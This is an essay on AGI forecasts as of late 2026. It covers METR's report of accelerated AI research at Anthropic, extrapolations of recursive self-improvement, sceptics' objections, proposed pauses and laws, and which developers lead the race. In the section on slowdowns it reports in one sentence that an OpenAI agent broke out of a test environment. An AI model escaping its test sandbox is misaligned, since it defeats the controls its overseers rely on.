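The surprise could also mean that METR was wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave a speed-up of this size a 4% chance before the report, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't (the 80% and 10% are invented). After the report, the forecaster should think it 25% likely that the speed-up is real. Lifland and colleagues became much more confident than that, so they must either have lost much of their confidence in the old model or think METR is very unlikely to be wrong.

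They concluded that, without a deliberate slowdown, a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely at some point in 2027, rather than settling on the February date. That conclusion is also consistent with most of the later dates in the table.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra had reached a similar date four days earlier with a much simpler argument. She started from her estimate of a tenfold labor uplift and reasoned that better AI would speed researchers up further, which would produce better AI sooner. If the acceleration compounds this way, her "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year, or by about November 2027.

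This could happen if Anthropic is progressing at twice the old rate in October 2026 and every further two years' worth of progress doubles the pace again. The next two years' worth would then take six months, the following two would take three months, and the two after that would take six weeks. However many steps followed, the total would never exceed a year.

The answer depends heavily on the details of the speed-up. If the pace rises smoothly from twice the old rate instead of jumping to four times at the start, the same assumption gives about 17 months, or March 2028. If doubling the pace takes four years' worth of progress instead of two, the date is about September 2029.

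If *A* in the feedback equation stands for effective compute, and a year of ordinary progress multiplies it tenfold, then *a* − *b* is about 0.15 when the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress and about 0.075 when it doubles with every four years' worth. Both values are positive, and nobody can measure *a* − *b* accurately enough to choose between them. Mowshowitz makes the general point that small changes in how fast things accelerate can dramatically change when they happen.

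Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, so it would be unfair to treat it as her forecast. But it shows that anyone who accepts METR's figures needs a reason to expect the acceleration to stop. METR found no obvious reason for it to stop in the next year, though outsiders can't check its analysis.

### How likely is it that AI takes over research in 2027?

The chance of AGI in 2027 is the chance that AI takes over AI research that year, multiplied by the chance that AGI follows before the year ends. An AI that beat the top experts at virtually everything would also beat them at AI research, so AGI can't come first. The table calculates this for some invented values.

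| Chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | AGI follows by December: 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 13% | 19% |
| 45% | 11% | 23% | 34% |
| 70% | 18% | 35% | 53% |

The highest estimate in the November forecast is a 65% chance that AGI arrives before 2028. Whoever made that estimate must therefore give the Superhuman AI Researcher at least a 65% chance of arriving by then, and a considerably higher one unless they think AGI is almost certain to follow within months.

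Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and thinks the evidence is noisier than the new forecasts suggest. He also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance, and says a plan for AI should work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. He and the AI Futures Project disagree only slightly, mostly about how far to extend a short trend.

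Tadepalli doubts the trend itself. If he is right about experiment compute, AI's own contribution is much smaller than 1.7. He expects it to be higher than the 1.1 that OpenAI's staff survey implies, but not by much.

The research taste extrapolation is a partial reply, since it depends on how fast AI is improving and not on why. But the cause affects how long the pace can last. A company can keep improving its AI researchers for as long as research goes well, but it can't give them compute above the usual trend indefinitely. This part of the dispute depends on how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI, which the company's own records could largely settle.

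The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to extrapolating Anthropic's chart of automation levels, which shows how much of the company's research AI does and with how much supervision. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the chart and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the highest of the chart's five levels was still at 0%, so it had no trend to extend, and any date for full automation has to be inferred from the lower levels.

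Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI comes to do all the tasks that people can specify. People would still do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He cites programming as a precedent. In the past year, AI has come to write nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still need programmers. The companies release software moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

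He also says that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas. His argument doesn't rely on the poor results of AI agents in his own group's research tests, since he thinks developers may soon overcome those weaknesses.

METR's report answers part of this. It measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, not how much code or how many experiments its staff produced, so extra activity that didn't improve the models would not have raised the estimate. But the index covers only work with clear instructions and gradable results, which is the work that Narayanan expects AI to take over. He disagrees with the extrapolations about whether the remaining human work will shrink to nothing. A Superhuman AI Researcher is by definition one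 that would make a company willing to lose all its human researchers, so that remaining work must disappear before one can exist.

Ramez Naam (2026) gave a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* on 27 September, before METR's report came out. According to Smith's summary, Naam thinks an intelligence explosion is not imminent. That position was easier to defend when outsiders could see only the scores of Anthropic's released models.

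Naam later found that time horizons in OpenAI's internal use grew far more slowly than METR's chart implied, which is a better reply to the November forecasts. If that is also true at Anthropic, Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast without its models improving twice as fast at running research. So his dispute with the forecasters depends on whether gains on tests carry over to real work. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that some do, but interviews are a poor way to measure how much.

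### From AI research to AGI

Tadepalli's main objection is about what happens after AI has taken over AI research. METR studied only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Model assumes that more of the same research leads from a Superhuman AI Researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so in the model any sign of faster AI research is also a sign of earlier AGI. People who expect AGI late often reject this assumption because they think progress in other fields depends on things outside the lab, such as collecting data about work that has little to do with AI.

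Tadepalli finds that view plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to argue for it. He claims only that METR's report doesn't bear on it, so the report gives someone who held the view before November no reason to abandon it. He seems to be right, which means the report supports a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 much better than it supports an AGI in 2027.

Mowshowitz gives the usual reply, that anyone with a Superhuman AI Researcher can use it to build better AI and will quickly end up with one that can do everything else. As a partial precedent, AI researchers have built models that do well in law and medicine exams, though few of them are lawyers or doctors. They did it by finding suitable data and training methods, which is part of the job a Superhuman AI Researcher would take over. It could also design simulated workplaces for models to practise in.

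How quickly it could do this depends on the kind of work. An AI that writes contracts can practise on millions of existing ones. To learn whether an AI can manage a project for six months, a company has to wait six months or build a simulation it trusts. Faster research only helps with the simulation. The dispute is over whether good data and reliable feedback for other kinds of work can keep pace with better methods. The AI Futures Model assumes that they can, and Lifland conceded in August that this probably makes its dates a little early.

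Even people who accept the reply face a problem with timing. *AI 2027* puts a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and superintelligence in December. If AI takes over research in July 2027, as two of the November calculations suggest, progress could be slower than in the scenario and AGI could still arrive that year. If AI takes over research in December, AGI would have to follow within weeks to arrive in 2027. Three of the simple methods give late 2027 or mid 2028 for when AI takes over research, in which case the first AGI would probably arrive in 2028 or later.

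Someone can accept the feedback argument without expecting AGI in 2027. Dwarkesh Patel believes that recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, but expects it by 2030. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel largely agrees with the reader about current models. He has argued for a year and a half that they are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and he thinks it "totally wrong" to say that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

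## What could make AGI arrive later?

Patel's complaint that AI can't learn on the job is one of the main reasons to expect AGI later than the November forecasts. Current methods may lack that ability and others, and more chips might not supply them. Definitions that include physical work could add a further wait, as could jobs that AI can learn only by doing them in the real world. Governments and companies may also choose to slow down, a possibility that the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. (The limits on money, chips and power that could slow growth around 2030 are a separate reason.)

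### Are current methods enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Sceptics often quote this figure, but it doesn't include a date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees only a 25% chance that existing methods are enough. They give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if existing methods are enough, and a 30% chance if a new idea is needed. This person would have answered the AAAI's question with the majority, but their overall probability of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 43%.

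It is also unclear what the respondents meant by "current approaches". Much of the improvement since the survey has come from reinforcement learning on practice tasks, which some respondents might call scaling and others a new method.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, or between late 2030 and late 2045. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall.

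Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he thought models resembled the first.

Later results have weakened this argument but not refuted it. Astra succeeded at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training is no longer credible. But Astra did much worse on simulated office work, so it may still have a milder form of the weakness Sutskever described.

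### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, raised a related objection with Patel in September 2025. He argued that language models learn to imitate what people write, while animals and people learn from what happens when they act. Reinforcement learning does teach models from the results of their actions, but almost all of it happens before release, so a model at work can repeat a mistake it made days earlier unless somebody has given it a written note about it.

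Notes can help a great deal, as Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with preserved reasoning showed. But a game is much shorter than a job, and an employee with ten years at a company knows far more than would fit in a set of notes.

Companies can also train each new model on the previous model's mistakes. But this takes months and requires customers to share their data, and the new model has to learn the habits of thousands of workplaces at once.

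This weakness matters less for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would work inside the company that trains it. The company could retrain it on the company's own experiments and discussions as often as necessary. Top-Expert-Dominating AI would have to beat experts at virtually all mental tasks, including those where the expert's advantage is long experience of one organisation. So if learning on the job needs a breakthrough, that is a stronger reason to doubt that AGI will arrive in 2027 than to doubt that AI will take over AI research that year.

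People usually reply that automated researchers would find the missing method themselves. They might, but AGI could then arrive only after these researchers exist, find the method and train a model that uses it.

### LeCun's case against text

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI. These systems learn to predict what will happen in the physical world, including the results of their own actions.

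His latest version of the argument compares two amounts of data, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A typical large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, so

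16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about as much data through sight alone as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training only on text will never produce human-level AI, because text leaves out most of what people know about objects, space, and cause and effect.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that vision is necessary. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and are as intelligent as anyone else. They do learn by touching and moving, so LeCun may still be right that some contact with the world is needed.

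The conclusion also applies to models trained only on text, which the leading companies have stopped building. Their models now train on images as well as text, and practise tasks in simulated environments. Even if LeCun is right about text alone, that doesn't rule out AGI from the descendants of today's models. His stronger claim, that the whole approach is a dead end, would rule it out, but the data comparison doesn't establish that claim.

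LeCun has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the heads of the companies he criticises.

### Judgement without an answer key

In IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), LeCun accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the predictable sequences in those fields. Others think the models are more limited. A paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, which IT之家 also describes, argued that language models can't replace human genius because they can't make its creative leaps.

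That claim no longer holds, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. People would have called the proof creative if a mathematician had found it.

The sceptics' best evidence now comes from work that a computer can't check as it can a proof. The AI evaluations that models designed for METR in November were all useless, and six leading models failed to meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. A model can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that passes, but it can't do that with business plans, because nobody knows which plan is good until long after choosing it.

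Developers can partly get around this by having experts write marking schemes, or by training one model to judge another's work, but such judges are easier to fool than a proof checker. No one knows how quickly models are improving at this kind of work, so the argument supports a later date but doesn't show how much later.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make people who expect AGI late reconsider: AI completing several-week software projects without help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Astra's week-long tasks are too short to meet the first, but if the recent trend continues, AI will meet it in the first half of 2027. Neither development would be much evidence about AI's judgement in other fields, since software is unusually easy to check.

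### Robots and slow feedback

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that no robot could do a job without being trained for it, and that no car could drive itself everywhere a person can. A teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. IT之家 quotes him as saying that language has proved easy for machines and the real world hard.

The first part of this is already less true than it was. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* announced that a real humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. But simulations leave out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle, and packing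 car parts is one narrow job. A robot plumber would need to handle as wide a range of tasks as the first system, as reliably as the second does its one job.

How much robotics delays AGI depends almost entirely on the definition. HLMI requires skilled robots that are cheaper than people, which would probably have to be mass-produced. A single dexterous robot would be enough for the "strong" Metaculus question, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI and LEAP's test require no robots.

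Slow experiments could delay AGI, but only if an AI needs to see the results of many of them before it can run one well. A two-year drug trial takes two years whoever runs it. That wait alone doesn't count against an AI, because every definition compares it with people, who would have to wait just as long.

Suppose an AI needs feedback from 10,000 six-month projects to become as good as an expert manager. If enough organisations allowed it, 10,000 copies could each run one project and pool the results after six months. But if the copies have to apply each round of lessons before they can learn the next, five rounds would take two and a half years, however many copies there are. An AI that started in January 2027 would then not finish until the middle of 2029, unless better simulations shortened the process.

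This is the strongest form of Tadepalli's doubt about the step from AI research to AGI. It requires only that some expert skills depend on slow feedback, and those skills are hard to exclude from a definition of AGI that covers "virtually all" tasks.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguish three stages: inventing new methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, and adoption is often the slowest because organisations have to rearrange their work and mistakes in fields such as medicine are dangerous.

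One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

The argument from slow adoption is mostly about AGI's effects rather than its arrival. If a company finishes a system that beats every expert, the system is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI that day, even if hospitals take twenty years to trust it. Slow adoption could delay LEAP's date, though, because the system has to be on sale and most of the panel has to be convinced.

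Narayanan and Kapoor make one argument that applies to AGI itself. They think AI can learn many skills only through use, so slow adoption also slows the learning. Self-driving cars had to spend years on real roads under supervision, because data on rare and dangerous situations is hard to collect any other way. If law or management is similar, a laboratory will have to release weaker systems and learn from their use before it can build an expert one.

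They also doubt that AGI is a useful milestone. Their later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), argues that reaching any particular level of ability would not have sudden economic effects. Someone who agrees can accept almost any date for AGI and still expect the economy to change over decades.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which describes the main disagreement as a difference in paradigm. The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will be so capable that today's calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

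This reply is convincing about AI research but much less so about everything else. An AI company is close to an ideal adopter because its staff understand the technology, it owns the tools, and most of its experiments need no outside approval. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts therefore does little to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher. But if an AGI also needs knowledge that hospitals and courts hold, it can't get all of it from more laboratory research. The reply depends on the disputed assumption that sufficiently good methods would make up for the missing experience.

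### Choosing to slow down

Anthropic was due to start pretraining its next model in November 2026 but postponed it until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) announced the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and better alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). He says no incident prompted the delay.

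Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, though he thinks it is slightly too low.

A company can lose its lead in a close race through a six-week delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the January run can presumably use methods that the company would otherwise have found after the run began. The estimate covers only the postponed run. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety, which could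 slow it further.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He suggests the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of such waiting periods, as did Gould and Bostock.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
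| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

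Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He hoped this might give safety work an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would gain less time than that.

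In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but the simulated delays are shorter because research continues during a wait.

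These delays also slow one company, or every company if all adopt the same rule. If Anthropic waits alone and a competitor is a month behind, the first AGI arrives at most a month later.

OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI can surpass human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the plan, which Altman and Brockman also published on 30 November. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The plan does not specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

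Even a strict limit on AI capabilities might not delay AGI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If the first limit were above human level, companies could build an AGI without reaching it. OpenAI also suggests measuring progress by how well models predict text. Models that predict text better are usually more capable in other ways, but the measure misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. A company could therefore stay under a limit based on this measure while its models became much more capable.

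In September one of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment, and Constantin reports that the company then halted work on its strongest models for a time. OpenAI says it did so "at a real competitive cost". A more serious incident, which nobody can predict the timing of, could lead to a longer pause.

### Laws and international agreements

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Congress had passed none of them by 4 December.

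- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably delay AGI least.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This could delay a public AGI by months without delaying one in a laboratory.
- The SAFE AI Act would let a government testing centre limit how fast companies' models improve, or how much compute and other inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

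Only the SAFE AI Act clearly targets progress inside companies, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects AI to take over AI research. But the government could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, so the law could still matter in 2027 if the government were willing to use that power.

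Some people want far longer delays. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project went further the same month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

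Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so the United States could not safely slow down that much alone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. If companies and governments follow Amodei, deliberate slowdowns will probably delay AGI by months. An agreement like the one Lifland wants does not exist, but it could delay AGI by a decade or more.

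### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 also gives AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These views are compatible because the forecast assumes that nobody substantially slows down. A forecast of what will actually happen must also account for the chance of a slowdown.

A slowdown is more likely if AI is advancing quickly, so the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is on course for AGI by the end of 2027. If it is, the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent this is 40%, and if it isn't, the chance of a slowdown is 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is then 50% × 60%, or 30%. Multiplying 50% by 75%, the overall chance of no slowdown, gives 38%, which is too high because most of the slowdowns happen in the cases where AGI would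 otherwise have arrived early.

Forecasts that make no such assumption, like those on Metaculus, already include the chance of a slowdown. Expectations about politics may therefore explain part of the gap between these forecasts and the AI Futures Project's dates. They probably don't explain much of the gap between the Project's dates and LEAP's median of 2050, because nearly everyone would have to expect a very long slowdown.

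The assumption also makes the forecast harder to judge afterwards. If 2027 ends without an AGI, the forecasters could fairly say that a long international pause had left the forecast untested, but not that Anthropic's six weeks had, since by their own model those delayed AGI by two or three days. People could disagree about whether anything between these extremes was "substantial".

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters estimate how different policies would change AGI's arrival date, because a government can't tell from a single probability what its choices would achieve. Lifland's estimates for waiting periods are an example, although they depend on a model in which the speed-up METR reported in November had less than a 4% chance.

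## How many developers could get there first?

If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will probably build it first. Their best public models were less than two months apart in late 2026. A later date would give other developers time to catch up, including companies that don't exist yet.

### Counting AGI projects

Two surveys tried to list every project working on AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

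The field hardly grew between the two surveys, from 70 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020. The first survey had counted only 45, but the second also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and found enough older projects to raise the 2017 count to 70. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 projects were new. The total of 72 is a minimum, because the second survey used only public information and searched mainly in English.

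Very few of the 72 projects were in a position to build an AGI. The largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Neither brain project has a model in today's rankings. Anthropic, which now leads those rankings, was founded in 2021.

The surveys counted projects by their goals, which are a poor guide to their capabilities. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many groups that said they were focused on AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and listed these separately. They also left out some AI groups at large technology companies because those groups worked on narrow AI. Yet such groups already had the money, chips and staff to switch to AGI whenever they chose.

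Money matters more now than it did in 2020. Many companies could afford a final training run at about $140 million, but far fewer could pay for all the experiments that come before it.

### The field in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the index, so it is harder for developers to train their models to pass.

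| Developer | Model | Score | Points behind | Approximate time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 3 | 25 days |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 | 6 weeks |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M4 | 47 | 18 | 5 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 19 | 5 months |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | 21 | 6 months |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.4 | 42 | 23 | 6 months |

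MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI are Chinese. The leader's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and those for OpenAI and Google come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day after that ranking, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found it slightly better than Carbon. Meta's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index*. Meta also has a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places and the tenth-placed model scored 51, so no other developer's model can have scored higher than 51.

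The last column of the table converts points into time at about eight days per point. That is the rate at which the best score rose from 57, for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, to 65, for Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The rate is uncertain because it rests on only two releases, and equal steps on the index may not be equal improvements.

Comparing dates avoids both problems. By 18 November, OpenAI and Google each had a model that beat Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's best from about late September, so both companies were less than two months behind. In December, all other developers still scored well below what Astra had scored at the start of September, so they were more than three months behind.

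Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 25 days by this measure, is shorter than the six weeks by which it has delayed its next pretraining run.

The gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the tests used to measure it. According to Huxiu, it grew from 4 points in January to 18 in December. But in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the previous version of the index, ahead of Astra and behind only Opus 5.5, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Days later, the new version put the same model 12 points behind Opus 5.5 instead of 3. So the new tests added nine points to the gap, and new models have added only six since then.

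The new tests are probably a better guide to the race for AGI because they put more weight on private questions and long, complex tasks. Still, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring every model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

The ranking also changes quickly. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers, behind Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI as well as the two leaders. Ten weeks later it was third. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had already matched Astra on the old tests, so the new ones don't explain the rise.

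The leaders are further apart on other tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports results on 60 coding tasks that call for the judgement of a very senior engineer, such as choosing a design for an unfamiliar system and spotting hidden risks. Anthropic's best model scored 51%, OpenAI's 34%, Moonshot's and Alibaba's 17%, and Meta's and Google's 16%. These models were older than Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so Google may have caught up. But if the first AGI comes from AI that runs research, this sort of judgement matters more than general knowledge, and Google may be further behind than its index score implies.

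### What the public scores leave out

The index covers models that companies have released or shown to testers, and the first AGI will probably exist inside a company before it is released or shown to testers. Anthropic took about three months to go from testing Claude Mythos Preview to releasing a model of the same class for general use, which is longer than the measured gap between the top three developers. If one of these developers waits three months before each release and another waits two weeks, the ranking could easily put the wrong one in front.

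Safeguards can also lower a score. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with its "default fallback" switched on, and in Anthropic's earlier Fable model, a fallback of this kind passed some requests to a weaker model. The underlying model may therefore score higher than 65 without the fallback.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester pays for. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 per task to reach 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reached 57 for about a dollar. Customers may not want to pay about 26 times as much for eight more points, but a company trying to automate its own research might. Two companies with equally good models could therefore get quite different amounts of work from them, depending on how many chips they can spare.

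### Who forecasters expect to win

Volunteers on Metaculus have been forecasting the winner since August 2025, in *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025). Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the favourite for the first few months and again in June 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft led a play-money market on Manifold, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, in November 2025. Around the same time, The Information reported that Google DeepMind led two other Manifold markets.

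| | Volunteers, 2025 | Play-money market, November 2025 | Volunteers, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 35% | 24% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 29% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 18% | 12% | 26% |
| Everyone else | 26% | 36% | 19% |
| Effective number of contenders | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

The last row turns each set of shares into a single number. The method is to square each share, add up the squares and divide one by the total. Economists use the same sum to measure how concentrated a market is. For June 2026, it gives

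1 / (0.331² + 0.264² + 0.216² + 0.105² + 2 × 0.042²) = 4.2

Four developers with equal chances would give an answer of 4. If one had a 97% chance and the others had 1% each, the answer would be barely more than 1.

The 0.105 in the calculation is the share for "Other", which covers every developer that Metaculus doesn't list. Treating "Other" as one contender makes the effective number slightly too low. If its 10.5% were spread over many developers with tiny chances, the effective number would be 4.4. The two shares of 0.042 are based on the assumption that the two remaining options split their 8.4% evenly, and the 2025 figure is based on a similar assumption. The Manifold market divides the unlisted developers more finely, with 10% for another company, 9% for governments and 0.7% for universities, non-profits and independent researchers.

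Between 2025 and June 2026, the combined share of the three leading companies rose from 74% to 81%, and nearly all of the increase went to Anthropic. Only 78 people had answered by June, all of them before Astra, Google's autumn models and METR's report on Anthropic.

The effective number measures how unsure forecasters are about the winner, not how close the race is. If they knew that one of four companies had an unbeatable lead but had no idea which, the effective number would still be 4. It also doesn't show who would come second. The time gaps on the index are more useful for that, and they suggest that two companies would follow the first within a couple of months, with several more perhaps three to six months behind.

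These shares also cover every date on which AGI might arrive, and the question stays open until the end of 2075. In June, the same website's median for "strong" AGI was December 2032. Forecasters who made Alphabet the favourite were presumably thinking of its profits, its own AI chips and its long record in research, which could matter over six years regardless of its place in the rankings that summer. Anyone who expects AGI in 2027 should give more weight to the current leaders and much less to "Other". A similar list in 2020 would have had to include Anthropic under "Other", because the company did not exist yet.

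In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87% chance that a for-profit company would build the first AGI and an 11% chance that a government project would. Fitzgerald and colleagues had found no large government project in 2020, but the forecasters expect one. Their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects is February 2028, with a one-in-four chance that it launches after July 2033 or never. That forecast is consistent with the 11% if such a project would start too late to be first, or would mostly pay companies to do the work. A project of that size could also merge several contenders into one.

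### What narrows the field

The clearest barrier is the supply of chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that the American side has computing power equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of fewer than 50,000. American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying more of the best chips, even if they have the money.

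AI could also help the leading developers by doing some of their research. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from less than 1% to 26%. AI agents now do an average of 5.7 working days of work per day for each OpenAI researcher, up from half a day.

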